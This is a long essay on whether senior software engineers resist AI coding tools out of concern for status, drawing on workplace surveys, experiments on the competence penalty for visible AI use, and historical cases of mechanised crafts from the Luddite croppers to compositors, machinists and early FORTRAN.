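Many of these seniors also expected a kind of elitism to develop around the ability to code without AI. If they are right, that skill could become more prestigious as it becomes rarer. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026), a separate study based on interviews with eight juniors about to enter the workforce and six seniors with at least six years' experience, suggests that entry-level tasks are passing from juniors to seniors who work with AI.

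Concern about standing was clearest among testers. A test manager with 25 years' experience at the Danish company avoided more advanced uses of AI because she thought a mistake would have worse consequences for her than for someone in another role. "A tester is easier to fire than an architect," she said. Her comment is about keeping her job, but the researchers interpret her caution as protecting her professional standing.

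*Role and Identity Work of Software Engineering Professionals* criticises Schmitt and colleagues for ignoring such differences between roles, and describes a pecking order in software teams. It cites a survey of 220 professionals in India, Canada, Cuba and China, in which one of the main drawbacks of a career in testing was being treated as "a second-class citizen". Generative AI may turn developers into testers of code that they didn't write. They could then lose standing because testing is less respected, even if no junior caught up with them. Nobody seems to have tested this idea, which is more specific than most versions of the status hypothesis and would apply to developers at every level.

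In the survey by Schmitt and colleagues, five of 15 seniors but only one of 11 juniors feared that colleagues would think them less skilled if they knew that they used AI. Six seniors and one junior feared the same about their superiors. The numbers are small enough that the difference could be chance. If it is real, seniors in 2023 worried more than juniors about losing respect for using AI themselves, a worry that does not depend on whether AI made other people better.

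Few seniors mention respect, but that is only weak evidence that they don't care about rank. Admitting that you don't want junior colleagues to catch up with you sounds petty, while saying that you miss writing code is easy and even a little flattering. A few students in SimanTov-Nachlieli's experiments did admit to wanting to keep their lead, but they were writing about guessing people's weight from photographs. An engineer would have to make the same admission to an interviewer, about people he works with every day. We also can't treat the silence as evidence that seniors do care about rank, because that would again mean reading denial as defence.

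### Seniors who welcomed AI

Four of the five seniors whom Schmitt and colleagues interviewed in 2023 were already using AI, compared with four of the six juniors. One senior said that work that used to take a week now took three or four days, even though they had to sift out the tool's wrong answers. Another thought that companies that resisted the change would be in trouble.

At the Danish company, the architects were among the keenest users. One was delighted to have "a developer in my back pocket" for building prototypes. The paper also attributes to him the complaint that AI was taking away the fun parts and had made him "a prompt monkey". If the attribution is right, he was both enthusiastic and regretful, and a survey question about whether he was favourable to AI would have captured only one of those reactions.

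His case isn't unusual. The study's three heaviest users, who had progressed to running agents through automated multi-step work, were all among the ten of 21 interviewees who reported losing some of their craft identity. One was the man who had said that writing code was who he was. Other engineers adapted by deciding that their real job was to deliver software or look after the architecture, which is the kind of change in an identity's meaning that Petriglieri described. Some carried on without enjoying it.

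The researchers found little opposition to AI itself. They attributed low use mainly to clients' restrictions, a lack of useful applications in some roles, and the pressure of ordinary work. The company had also dropped its first tool, GitHub Copilot, after three months because engineers were unhappy with the quality of its code. It then missed its target of getting half of its software engineers to use AI.

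But determined opponents of the company's AI programme probably didn't take part. The head of the programme organised the recruitment, and volunteers had to contact her directly.

Mali and colleagues heard from nine people who had never programmed with AI. They expected that with AI they would do much less bug-fixing and write much less original code. People who used AI reported almost no change in either, though they may have counted AI-written code as original. The non-users may have been wrong about tools they hadn't tried, or the people who would lose the most may be the ones who avoid AI. Length of career doesn't explain their refusal, since five of the nine had less than five years' experience.

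## Does being seen to use AI cost an engineer respect?

An engineer can lose respect because of AI even if no colleague catches up with her. If people believe that only weak programmers need a machine's help, they rate her ability lower when they know she used AI, however good the result. Researchers call this lower rating the competence penalty. A few of the seniors Schmitt and colleagues surveyed in 2023 feared it.

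An engineer who fears the competence penalty has a reason to avoid AI or hide her use of it. She needn't mind whether her colleagues use it, unlike an engineer who fears that AI-assisted colleagues will overtake her.

### The same code with a different label

Phyliss Jia Gai, Jiayi Hou and Yanping Tu tested for the penalty at a large Chinese technology company with nearly 29,000 software engineers. The company had installed an AI coding tool on every work computer and promoted it for a year. Only 41% of the engineers had ever used it, according to HR Reporter's *‘Competence penalty’*, which interviewed Gai.

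The researchers gave more than 1,000 of the engineers identical Python code to evaluate. They told each one, at random, that the author was a man or a woman and had worked alone or with AI. Engineers who thought AI had helped rated the author 9% less competent on average. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026) reports this gap as 0.31 standard deviations, which is about the size of the gaps in SimanTov-Nachlieli's experiments on rank. Among reviewers who had not adopted the tool, the gap was 0.46 standard deviations.

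LeadDev reports a larger penalty for women (13%) than for men (6%), rising to 26% when men who didn't use the tool rated women who did. Gai told HR Reporter that men faced no penalty, perhaps because 6% was too small to distinguish from chance. Reviewers rated men's and women's work as equally good, so the extra penalty for women wasn't a judgement about their code.

Gai said that senior men who hadn't adopted the tool imposed the penalty most often. They may have been defending the worth of their own skills by disparaging people who did without those skills, one of the responses to identity threat that Petriglieri described. But a reviewer could also reasonably rate the author lower, because good code is weaker evidence of ability if a machine may have written most of it. That doesn't explain why women were penalized more than men for the same code, though, and reviewers who had never used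 the tool may have overestimated how much it did.

The engineers anticipated the penalty. Those who expected a larger one were less likely to have used the tool, even after the researchers controlled for other opinions about AI. This is a correlation, so the decision not to use the tool may have come before the expectation.

Female engineers said they had no objection to the tool and found it useful, but many still didn't use it. In the first month, 9% of men and 5% of women had adopted it, and after a year, 43% and 31% had. The gap grew from 4 to 12 percentage points, which HR Reporter describes as widening, but women's adoption rate rose from 56% of men's to 72%.

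Older engineers also used the tool less than younger ones. Gai groups them with women, as people who already feel insecure at work and can't risk further damage to their reputations. If she is right, the people who avoided AI to protect their reputations had the least secure ones, and the most respected engineers were judging them. The status hypothesis predicts the opposite, though age is a poor proxy for respect and the published accounts don't separate the two.

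### What strangers think of AI users

Outside engineering, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) report four experiments with 4,439 participants in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*. Dolan (2025) describes each experiment in *People who use AI may pay a social price*.

In one experiment, 497 people imagined doing a task at work with either a generative AI tool or an ordinary dashboard. Those who imagined using AI expected managers and colleagues to see them as lazier, less competent and easier to replace, and were less willing to tell anyone what they had used.

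Another experiment found that this fear was justified. In it, 1,215 people rated imaginary employees who had received help from AI, from a colleague or from nobody, and they rated the AI users lowest for competence, diligence and independence. The researchers varied the employees' age, gender and occupation across 384 descriptions, and none of these changed the penalty. This conflicts with the larger penalty for women in the Chinese company, and it suggests that a 40-year-old is penalized about as much as a 25-year-old.

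The researchers then tested whether such judgements affect hiring. They asked 1,718 people to choose between candidates who used AI daily and candidates who never did, and tied their pay to how well the chosen candidate had done a visual task. Those who didn't use AI preferred candidates who didn't either, while frequent users tended to choose daily users. In the last experiment, the penalty for using AI disappeared when the job was one that AI obviously suits, such as sending personalised emails, and AI users seemed slightly better suited to it.

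The penalty also depends on how someone uses AI. In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, raters scored a physician's competence at an average of 5.99 without AI, 4.94 when the physician used AI to check a decision, and 3.71 when AI was the main tool. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the drops from the no-AI score are about 0.7 and 1.6 standard deviations, far larger than in the code experiment. If engineers judge one another similarly, someone who has an agent check her code would lose less respect than someone who has the agent write it.

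All these raters judged strangers or imaginary people. Reif told Dolan that the effect might be weaker among people who already know each other, and that the experiments couldn't show what happens when somebody with a long reputation for hard work starts using AI. Most senior engineers are in that position.

### When an evaluator can see

People may say they worry about their image without acting on it, so Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, measured what they do. In July 2025 he hired 450 Upwork freelancers with data-labelling experience. Each sorted 50 blurred photographs into 16 categories, such as dog or truck. An AI that was right 85% of the time then suggested a category, and workers could switch to its answer if it differed from theirs.

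A human-resources specialist would score everybody's work, and 30% of the workers would get a second job at double the $10 fee. Almog told some workers that the specialist would see only their accuracy, and told the others that the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All of them knew that the specialist was to judge only how accurately they would do the same task again with the same AI, so relying on the AI shouldn't have mattered.

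Being watched still made workers rely less on the AI. Workers whose reliance was visible switched to the AI's answer in 26.2% of cases, compared with 30.5% for those whose reliance was private. Their accuracy was also lower, at 76.4% compared with 79.1%. Over 50 photographs, being watched led the average worker to reject about two more good suggestions and get a little over one more answer wrong. Watched workers also spent two seconds longer on their first answers, without getting more of them right.

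Almog explains this with a simple model. A worker who cares only about accuracy should switch to the AI's answer whenever its chance of being right is higher than her confidence in her own. If the AI is right 85% of the time and she is 80% sure, she should switch. But if she thinks each visible switch hurts her score as much as losing 10 points of accuracy on that photograph, she will switch only when she is less than 75% sure. Between 75% and 85%, she will keep her own answer even though the AI's is more likely to be right.

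Almog also examined what workers thought their reliance on AI would reveal about them. After the task, they could choose a sentence for their public Upwork feedback that praised their effort, their skill or their confidence in their own judgement. When he told them the feedback would also show whether they had used AI more or less than average, the share choosing confidence in their judgement more than doubled. He had reminded these workers that heavy reliance might worry future employers, which probably raised their concern, but he hadn't told them which trait employers would doubt.

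Workers were just as cautious when they knew that Almog had vouched to the specialist for everybody's track record. Their fears had some basis. When he rehired some of them to score other workers, they marked people down slightly more for three extra switches to the AI than for one wrong answer, even though they earned more if they picked accurate partners.

Almog's experiment is the best evidence that image concerns reduce the use of AI, because it varied only what the evaluator could see. AI use fell modestly, by about 14%, and participants had money at stake as well as their image. In his companion experiment, people used AI less when watched even if being watched had no effect on their pay.

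Almog's workers were labelling photographs, so his results are only weak evidence about senior engineers. Employers pay them largely for their judgement, and if relying on AI looks like a lack of confidence in that judgement, senior engineers could have more to lose than juniors, who are still expected to need help. Almog's data do not support this, however, since workers with more experience on the platform reacted the same way as the rest.

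### Has the sign flipped?

Most engineers at the Chinese company had never used the tool, but by 2026 coding agents were routine and many employers were tracking who used them. Sugue reports that half of the developers in Adaptavist's October survey used AI mainly to show management that they were adopting it, and that 58% said AI use was becoming a formal measure of performance. These developers have reason to worry about being seen not to use AI.

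Colleagues' opinions have changed less uniformly than managers'. In spring 2026 the software company Atlassian showed 961 American office workers the same email summarising a business proposal. According to Atlassian's *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring*, people who read that the writer had used AI were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend the writer for an important project. They also rated the writer "10x lazier", which presumably means that ten times as many of them chose that description.

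The stigma of laziness almost vanished among participants who said their workplaces celebrated AI, and they rated AI users as more efficient than people who hadn't mentioned AI. Atlassian concludes that companies can remove the stigma by changing their culture. But it didn't assign people to cultures at random, and workers who like AI may be more likely to join such companies or to describe their own company that way.

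Programmers may no longer lose respect for being seen to use AI. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* tested for this penalty in code review at a time when AI use had become ordinary. The author's seniority biased reviews, but disclosing that the author had used AI did not. The paper had predicted that reviewers would think less of identical code if it carried a junior's name. Engineers were therefore still giving weight to rank, and admitting to AI use didn't take that away, which should reassure senior engineers who worry about their reputation.

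But the same paper also describes thirteen experiments by Schilke and Reimann, in which people trusted others less for disclosing AI use, even if they had only used it for proofreading. The effect was weaker among people who were keen on technology, but it didn't disappear. In the Duke hiring experiment, people who used AI themselves favoured other users. Most professional programmers now use AI, so it makes sense that the penalty would fade sooner among them than among other people.

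In many companies, being seen to use AI now seems to help an engineer's standing with managers rather than hurt it. Among fellow engineers, the effect looks closer to neutral than positive. Managers' pressure can also be financial, so an engineer who runs an agent because her bonus depends on it is protecting her pay rather than her colleagues' respect.

### Hiding AI use and putting it on show

The two pressures distort behaviour in opposite directions.

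| | Fear of the competence penalty | Pressure from managers |
|---|---|---|
| Use when nobody is looking | Higher than visible use | Lower than visible use |
| What people tell colleagues or bosses | They play down their use | They play up their use and enthusiasm |
| What people say anonymously | They find the tool more useful than they admit at work | They like the tool less than their usage suggests |

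An engineer can be under pressure to show that she uses AI and to hide it at the same time. She might keep an agent running all day for the usage dashboard and then tell her team that she wrote the difficult part herself.

The bottom right-hand cell of the table matches what developers told Adaptavist. If they could, 41% would remove AI agents from the workforce and 33% would rid the world of AI. Among mid-career and experienced developers the figures were 44% and 40%, so early-career developers must have been below 33% on the second question. That gap by experience is wider than the one Stack Overflow found in 2025, though a single survey with such a dramatic question is weak evidence. Career anxiety differed less by experience, at 52% of early-career and 57% of experienced developers. Employers' targets for AI use may have provoked some of this hostility.

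There is less evidence that people hide their use of AI. Almog cites a study by Ling, Kale and Imas in which people under-reported their use even in a university survey. In Atlassian's own poll of 1,006 workers, nearly 80% said they were entirely open about it with managers and peers. This suggests that only a minority were secretive by 2026, though some people who hide their use may not have admitted it in the poll.

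Someone who expects a penalty for using AI can avoid it or use it secretly. *AI Adoption Barrier That Managers Might Overlook, Says Duke Researchers* (Shein, 2025) quotes the Duke researchers mentioning both possibilities. Why people choose one over the other is still a matter of hypothesis. One idea is that both come from shame, when AI makes people doubt their own competence. A more practical possibility is that people hide their use where they can and avoid AI where they can't. Almog's workers couldn't hide their use because he recorded every switch. Company coding agents keep similar records, but a chatbot on a personal phone does not.

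The distinction affects what employers should do. Gai advises against making engineers disclose AI use, because those who expect a penalty will stop using it or lie. Laura McDonough of Canada's Future Skills Centre, whom HR Reporter also interviewed, thinks openness is still worthwhile for now, despite the drawbacks. She has a strong case in software, since a reviewer who doesn't know that an agent wrote the code may not look for the mistakes agents make.

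A company could find out which pressure is stronger by turning off its AI usage dashboards for randomly chosen teams and telling them so. AI use in those teams would fall if engineers had mostly been using it to impress their managers, and rise if they had been avoiding it for fear of looking incompetent.

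## What happened when earlier skilled trades were mechanised?

Before engineers, other skilled workers saw machines take over the work that people respected them for. This happened to English cloth finishers around 1812, American compositors in the 1890s, and machinists after the Second World War. We know how these cases ended, and the workers' losses differed. Some lost pay and jobs, some lost control or rank, and a few lost all of these.

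The surviving documents tend to support material explanations, because workers in a dispute mostly wrote petitions, wage demands and threats to people who could give them money or work. In 1786 Yorkshire cloth workers petitioned the merchants against scribbling machines, which prepared wool for spinning. In the text, given in *A Petition Against Machinery by Yorkshire Cloth Workers 1786* (2017), they counted 170 machines south-west of Leeds and complained that these had put thousands out of work, left families without support, and taken away the chance to bring children up to labour. The last complaint may show attachment to the trade, but a trade was also how a child would later earn a living. Workers asking merchants for help had no reason to mention hurt pride, so the lack of complaints about rank in such documents doesn't show that they didn't care about it.

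### The croppers

Croppers, also called shearmen or cloth dressers, finished woollen cloth by cutting the nap, the raised surface fibres, with hand shears that weighed forty or fifty pounds. Binfield (2004), in *Writings of the Luddites*, describes the two machines that threatened them. The gig mill raised the nap and the shearing frame cut it, so someone with much less skill and experience could finish a piece of cloth. He says the frames couldn't match the quality of hand-cropped cloth, but an older economic history, *The Industrial Revolution*, calls the machines' work "cheaper and better".

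According to *'Engines of Mischief'* (Randall, 2006), the croppers had one of the most powerful craft unions outside London, and nobody could challenge their position until gig mills began to spread around 1800. The law had banned gig mills since the sixteenth century, but Parliament repealed the old regulations on the woollen trade in 1809, and mill owners could then install the machines freely. Workers valued protections of this kind. Thompson (1963), in *Une armée de justiciers*, the French edition of his chapter on the Luddites, reports that petitions to keep or extend the apprenticeship rules collected 300,000 signatures in 1813 and 1814.

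The croppers around Huddersfield began breaking shearing frames in February 1812, calling themselves followers of General Ludd, a name they borrowed from stocking makers in Nottinghamshire. On 22 February about a hundred men with blackened faces attacked two workshops, and their leader called the roll by number instead of name. They were often selective. In the village of Honley, they smashed a new frame that its owner had already dismantled out of fear, but left his hand shears alone.

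By early April most small masters had taken down their frames or lost them. Many had bought the frames reluctantly, because the large mills were undercutting them. The croppers then turned to the large mills. About 300 people wrecked one at Horbury, but a few days later the owner of Rawfolds mill and a guard of soldiers beat off an attack, and two attackers died. Later that month a group of men shot and killed another mill owner, William Horsfall. The government sent in thousands of troops, and many of the accused were hanged in January 1813. Binfield adds that trade reopened, food became cheaper and employers made some concessions.

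Machine-breaking sometimes delayed mechanisation. Shearmen in Wiltshire rioted in 1802, and according to an 1816 petition, Trowbridge had no gig mills or frames during the war. But hand cropping didn't survive for long. Figures from 1817 show that 1,170 of Yorkshire's 3,378 shearmen were out of work and 1,445 had only part-time work.

### Hobsbawm and Thompson on the Luddites

In *The machine breakers* (1952), the historian Eric Hobsbawm argued that many machine-breakers had nothing against machines and broke them as a deliberate tactic. The Nottinghamshire stocking makers smashed old and new frames alike to make employers raise wages, a method he called "collective bargaining by riot". It let scattered workers without strike funds stop production, and nobody could take their place while the machines were broken.

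When workers objected to a machine, Hobsbawm thought they were defending their jobs and their customary standard of life, in which he included "freedom and dignity" as well as wages. In the west of England around 1800, weavers organised against newcomers to their trade, while shearmen organised against machines. He argued that both groups were trying to control the supply of labour. Rioters in Lancashire in 1778–80 spared small spinning machines and destroyed the large ones that only a factory could use.

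He also explained that shearmen resisted longer and harder than other trades because they were highly skilled and well organised, and because employers still depended on them even after some of the work was mechanised. This explanation rests on their bargaining power rather than their pride. Senior engineers who can safely leave an AI agent switched off for a week are in a similar position.

E. P. Thompson gave more weight to rights. In a passage that Randall quotes, he places Luddism at the "crisis-point in the abrogation of paternalist legislation", when Parliament was imposing free markets on people who believed the law protected them. On this view, the croppers were angry partly because the state had withdrawn its recognition of their trade. History Today's *Yorkshire's Luddites* similarly traces the disturbances in part to the status of skilled labour in English law. A cropper could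 lose both his legal status and his colleagues' respect to the same machine.

In *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), Thompson also separates people's standard of life from their way of life. Someone can eat better and still be less free or less happy. His example is the hand-loom weaver on the edge of starvation, who still considered himself superior to a household servant, although servants as a group were among the better-off workers. This helps explain why a weaver would not want to become a servant, but it does not explain why workers broke looms.

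Fear of losing work and wages is enough to explain what the croppers did, though concern for their rank may have made them angrier. Many people who supported the Luddites had no threatened craft. Seven people died in the fighting that followed an attack on a power-loom mill at Middleton, in Lancashire. Randall reports that only two were cotton workers, and that the others were two miners, a baker, a joiner and a glazier. Merchants and manufacturers in the Rossendale valley had also passed resolutions against power looms.

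Concern for reputation is easier to see among the Nottinghamshire stocking makers. They objected to stockings that low-skilled workers cut from flat cloth and sewed up at the back, and a local newspaper explained in 1811 that they broke the frames because such goods were "disreputable to the trade". This complaint was partly commercial, since bad stockings could also ruin the market. But the stocking makers also cared about their status. They liked to think of themselves as artisans, though when one of their delegates met a group of London artisans in 1812, the Londoners treated him as an inferior.

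### The Linotype

A hand compositor picked metal letters out of a case one at a time, arranged them in a small tray, and spaced each line to the right width. After printing, he put every letter back. The Linotype, which the *New York Tribune* first used in 1886, mechanised most of this work. The operator typed on a keyboard, and the machine cast the whole line in hot metal. One operator could set several times as much text as a hand compositor.

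American compositors could lose their jobs to typesetting machines or to the people hired to run them. A publisher might replace men who had served an apprenticeship with typists, many of them women on lower wages. Burr (1993), in *Defending 'The Art Preservative'*, studied how printing trade unions defended what she calls "masculine craft status". She describes the arrival of machine typesetting at newspapers in the early 1890s as a crisis for men's domination of the work.

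The International Typographical Union, which represented the compositors, didn't try to keep the Linotype out. In 1889 it decided that only trained printers should run typesetting machines in union workplaces and that its local branches should set the pay. The union was in a good position to insist on this because daily newspapers lost sales every day of a strike, and trained printers made good operators because they already knew spelling, punctuation and layout.

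Demand for print mattered as much to employment as the union's rules did. Suppose 100 compositors working ten hours a day set 100 pages, and a machine lets each of them set four times as much. The newspapers then need only 25 compositors. But if cheaper typesetting leads them to print 300 pages, they need 75, and if the union also gets the working day cut to eight hours, they need 94. After the machines arrived, publishers did print far more, the union won shorter hours, and its membership was higher in the early 1900s than it had been before. Some older compositors still lost their jobs, and the depression that began in 1893 makes it hard to say how many of them the Linotype displaced.

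Burr concludes that the union effectively defended its members' status in the workplace. But keeping status and keeping jobs required the same rule, so the rule isn't evidence of which mattered more to the men. Another of the union's rules is better evidence. Advertisers often sent newspapers their advertisements ready to print, and the union made publishers pay its members to set them again, even though the newspapers then melted down the new type without using it. Members had reason to want that work for the paid hours, but not out of pride in their craft.

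Hobsbawm contrasts printers' acceptance of power presses after 1815 with their later fight over typesetting machines, which threatened "wholesale downgrading". The two cases are less comparable than they seem, because the compositors, who set the type, did not run the presses and had little to lose from faster ones.

### Stonecutters and bottle blowers

In *Chapters on machinery and labor*, the economist George Barnett (1926) compares the typesetters who faced the Linotype with two trades that did less well, the stonecutters and the glass-bottle blowers. The bottle blowers faced a semi-automatic machine and then a fully automatic one.

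The stone planer moved a block of soft stone back and forth under a blade to cut flat faces and straight mouldings, which had been the most routine part of a stonecutter's work. Stonecutters still did the carving and irregular shapes, which took the most skill. In Autor and Thompson's model, a machine like this should reduce the number of jobs and raise the pay of the workers who remain.

The stonecutters' union mostly tried to keep planers out or limit their use. It could do this in a city where contractors cut stone near the building site, but it had far less influence over stone that arrived already cut from quarry districts, and in time it had to accept the machine. Builders were also replacing cut stone with concrete and terracotta, so the trade would have shrunk even without the planer. The stonecutters' resistance is easy to explain by jobs alone, since the planer didn't threaten the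 work they were most admired for.

Bottle blowers were among the best-paid manual workers in the United States. The semi-automatic machines that came into use around 1900 did the blowing, but a worker still had to gather the right amount of molten glass. The union could therefore bargain over who did that work and what it paid. Michael Owens's automatic machine, which came into commercial use a few years later, also gathered the glass and needed no blower.

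The union could not claim skilled jobs that no longer existed, so it tried to make hand-blown bottles cheaper by accepting large cuts in piece rates and relaxing some of its rules on working time. By the mid-1920s machines made nearly all American bottles.

The blowers took lower pay to go on blowing glass. They may have valued the craft more than the money, or they may have accepted the cut because they would probably have earned even less in other work. Wage scales and union rules don't show which reason mattered.

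### London compositors and the computer

Cynthia Cockburn, a British sociologist, asked workers how they felt. By the 1970s the Linotype was the old technology. With computer typesetting, an operator typed text on an ordinary keyboard, and the computer worked out the spacing and line breaks. The machine produced columns on photographic paper, which compositors cut up and pasted onto a page. Journalists and telephone advertising staff could type straight into the system, which would make the compositors' typing unnecessary.

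London newspaper compositors were very well paid for manual workers. Their union, the National Graphical Association, controlled entry to the composing room, and nearly everyone who worked there was a man. The union insisted that its members do the final typing, even if someone else had already typed the words. Times Newspapers stopped publishing for almost a year from late 1978 in a dispute over staffing and new typesetting machines, then resumed without winning the right to let journalists type directly into the system. Elsewhere, the union agreed to retraining in return for job protection for its members.

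Cockburn's *Brothers* (1983), a study of these men, is based on interviews with fifty skilled print craftsmen, according to the synopsis at Blackwell's. Many disliked the new work even though they still had jobs and good wages. They had been proud of a noisy, hot and heavy trade that took years to learn. Now they sat at a keyboard that looked like a typist's or pasted strips of paper, and some felt that work a woman in an office could do wasn't really skilled.

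This is the best evidence in any of these cases that rank matters apart from pay. The men had moved into work that they and others respected less, as developers might if AI turned them into testers, rather than watching juniors catch up with them. Cockburn thought the threat to men's identity went back much further than the computer. Whiki's *Cockburn 1983*, a set of reading notes, quotes the book as saying that as women and children went to work in early factories, men "felt their masculine familial identity, along with their class identity, threatened".

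The two motives are still hard to separate completely. Typists earned much less than compositors, so a man who objected to doing a typist's work could have been worried about earning a typist's wage. Cockburn's subject was male dominance, and another interviewer might have heard more about financial worries. The compositors' fears for their jobs also proved justified. In January 1986 Rupert Murdoch moved his four national newspapers to a new plant at Wapping in east London. He dismissed about 5,500 striking print workers, and journalists typed their own articles into the computer. The strike failed a year later.

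However, the men Cockburn interviewed went on working. The new keyboards made them unhappy, but most used them. The union fought over who would use the keyboards and how many people the newspapers would employ. *Men and the making of change*, a chapter of the book, describes a workplace that employed only men, went through a period of threat, and then adapted to include women.

New York compositors bargained more openly for their own material interests. In 1974 their union let the main newspapers introduce computers as they liked, and in return the publishers guaranteed existing members jobs for life. The compositors kept their own pay but gave up the future of the trade, including the places apprentices would have taken.

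Between the 1960s and the 1980s, printing companies replaced letterpress, in which raised metal type presses ink onto paper, with offset lithography, in which a flat plate transfers the ink through a rubber roller. *Masculinity and material culture in technological transitions* (2016) finds that many letterpress machinists retrained for offset presses, which were faster and less tiring to run, and that unlike the compositors, they kept their traditional identity as craftsmen. They still ran large presses, and they and their colleagues still saw the work as a printer's job. Their case suggests that workers can accept a big change in skills more easily when the new job has the same meaning as the old one.

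### Braverman and the machinists

Harry Braverman, a coppersmith who became a publisher, proposed a general theory of such changes in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). He argued that managers in a capitalist economy tend to remove skill from work, because skilled workers know things that managers don't and can therefore decide how a job is done and how long it takes. In his account, managers collect that knowledge and give the planning to a separate office, while everyone else gets simple tasks with detailed instructions. Braverman called this the separation of conception from execution.

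He also described a direct saving, an idea he took from the nineteenth-century mathematician Charles Babbage. Suppose a job takes ten hours, but only two of them need a craftsman who earns $30 an hour. If the craftsman does the whole job, it costs $300. If somebody on $12 an hour does the other eight hours, it costs $156. The employer saves almost half without any improvement in technology, and the craftsman has only two hours of work.

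Braverman used numerical control as one of his main examples. A machinist using a conventional machine tool read a drawing, decided the order of the cuts and the speed of the tool, and guided it by hand. A numerically controlled machine, which engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed for the US Air Force around 1950, followed instructions on a punched tape instead. Companies usually had programmers write the tapes in an office, while the machinist loaded the metal and watched.

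In *Forces of Production* (1984), the historian David Noble described an alternative to numerical control that companies had in the 1940s, called record-playback. A machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded his movements, and the machine then repeated them, so the skill stayed in the workshop. Noble argued that managers and the military preferred numerical control partly because it let them take decisions away from machinists, even where it wasn't clearly cheaper.

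Noble's critics have a good reply for some kinds of work. The Air Force wanted aircraft parts with curved surfaces that had to be defined mathematically, and no machinist could cut them accurately enough by hand to make a useful recording. For simpler parts, his argument is stronger.

Machinists mostly kept their jobs at first, so they fought over pay and control. Noble's main example is General Electric's factory in Lynn, Massachusetts, where the union and the company argued over how highly to grade the people who ran the new machines. A job grade determines the wage and is also the company's official judgement of how much skill the job takes, so a lower grade would have reduced a machinist's pay and rank. Some operators used the machines' speed controls to run them more slowly than the programmers intended.

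In 1968 the company began an experiment that gave a group of machinists less supervision and more say over how they organised their work. It ended the experiment in 1975. Noble argues that it did so because managers didn't want to lose control, although doubts about the results are hard to rule out as a reason.

Machinists still needed skill as numerical control spread, because someone had to notice a worn tool, a faulty program or a hard spot in the metal. When manufacturers later built small computers into the machines, operators could write or correct the programs themselves. Maryellen Kelley surveyed American machining plants in the 1980s and found that operators in many of them did at least some of the programming.

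Her findings support one of the main objections to Braverman, that the technology doesn't determine how employers divide the work. Some employers want cheap labour, while others need workers who can solve problems and will cooperate. Andrew Friedman, a British economist, called the second approach "responsible autonomy".

Another objection is that Braverman followed particular crafts as they declined, and so paid less attention to new skilled jobs. Numerical control took decisions away from machinists but also created work for programmers, who would later face automation themselves. Studies of whole economies generally didn't find the overall fall in skill that his thesis seems to predict, although the new jobs usually went to people other than the workers whose crafts had declined.

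Critics also complained that Braverman portrayed workers as too passive. American compositors kept their position for decades because their union won control of keyboard work. Cockburn added that a job may count as skilled partly because a strong union of men has kept other people out of it, so a compositor's status could fall even if his new job was quite demanding.

The most important objection here is that Braverman deliberately wrote about what happened to work and left out how workers experienced it. His thesis can help predict which tasks an employer will try to take from senior engineers, but not whether the engineers will feel humiliated or whether that feeling will turn into opposition.

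### When rank mattered

| Trade | What the machine took over | Pay and jobs | Control and rank | What the workers did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croppers | Raising and cutting the nap | Most lost steady work | Lost both | Petitioned, then broke machines |
| American compositors | Picking, spacing and returning type | Most kept both | Largely kept both | Claimed the keyboard for union members |
| Stonecutters | Flat faces and straight mouldings | Jobs fell, partly for other reasons | Lost some control but kept the carving | Tried to exclude or limit the planer |
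| Bottle blowers | Blowing, then the whole job | Lost both | Lost both | Accepted lower rates to compete |
| London compositors | Spacing and casting type, then the typing | Largely kept both until 1986 | Lost rank first and control in 1986 | Claimed the keyboard but disliked using it |
| Letterpress machinists | Heavy manual work at the press | Many retrained | Kept their craft identity | Learned the new press |
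| Machinists | Guiding the cutting tool | Mostly kept jobs, with disputes over grades | Lost some control to programmers | Bargained and slowed the machines |

The threat to pay and jobs is enough to explain why the croppers, stonecutters and bottle blowers resisted mechanisation, and it explains most of what the American compositors did. Status may also have mattered to these workers, but they stood to lose it along with their work, so it is impossible to tell whether it was a separate reason to resist.

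Rank helps most in explaining the reaction of the London compositors, who were unhappy with their new work while their pay was still safe. It may also help explain whom they wanted to keep away from the keyboard. For machinists, control over the work seems more important than respect. A machinist who has to watch a tape-controlled machine make a bad cut can be angry even if everyone in the factory still admires him.

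Skilled workers were most willing to accept a machine when the same people ran it and the job kept its pay and its meaning. In coal mining, shot-firing and other new methods greatly increased output. Miners were famously conservative and riotous, but Hobsbawm found no important movement against these changes, because they did not affect the position of the hewers, who cut the coal. From the 1840s onwards, and more widely after the mid-1890s, British unions tried to "capture" new machines for their members instead of keeping them out.

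Most senior engineers have no union that could win them control of coding agents, but so far their employers have kept them on to direct and review the agents' work, which has had much the same result. In that respect they resemble the American compositors of the 1890s more than the croppers. The compositors kept their position until people outside the trade could type directly into the system. Engineers may lose theirs in a similar way if the accountants and managers who now write small programs with agents can one day make larger changes without an engineer's help.

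## How did earlier programmers and other experts take to tools that did part of their work?

In the 1950s some programmers built what they called "automatic programming" systems, which handed part of a programmer's work to the computer. The most successful was IBM's FORTRAN, whose designers wanted engineers and scientists to be able to write their own programs. John Backus, who led the FORTRAN team, recalled in *Programming in America in the 1950s* (1976) that many professional programmers behaved like priests defending their mysteries.

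### What the compiler took over

Between 1947 and 1949, Herman Goldstine and John von Neumann wrote what became the main early textbooks on programming. *Software as Labor Process*, by Ensmenger and Aspray, lists the six steps into which the textbooks divided programming. By the late 1950s, computers did roughly half of those steps for scientific programs.

| Step | Who or what did it by the late 1950s |
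|---|---|
| State the problem mathematically | People |
| Choose a numerical method | People |
| Estimate the errors the method will introduce | People |
| Scale the numbers so that they fit the machine | Floating-point arithmetic, first in software and then in the hardware |
| Work out how the program will behave as it jumps and repeats | People, with FORTRAN handling much of the detail |
| Write out the machine's instructions | Assemblers in part, then FORTRAN |

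An assembler let a programmer write a short name instead of a numerical code for each operation, and a label instead of the number of a storage location, but the programmer still chose nearly every instruction. FORTRAN was a compiler, which let the programmer write formulas in a language closer to ordinary mathematics. It translated each statement into about seven machine instructions on average, according to Backus (1958), in *Automatic Programming*. A programmer could write one statement to repeat a calculation for a thousand numbers, and the compiler worked out how to step through the computer's storage and use its three index registers, which kept track of where the data was.

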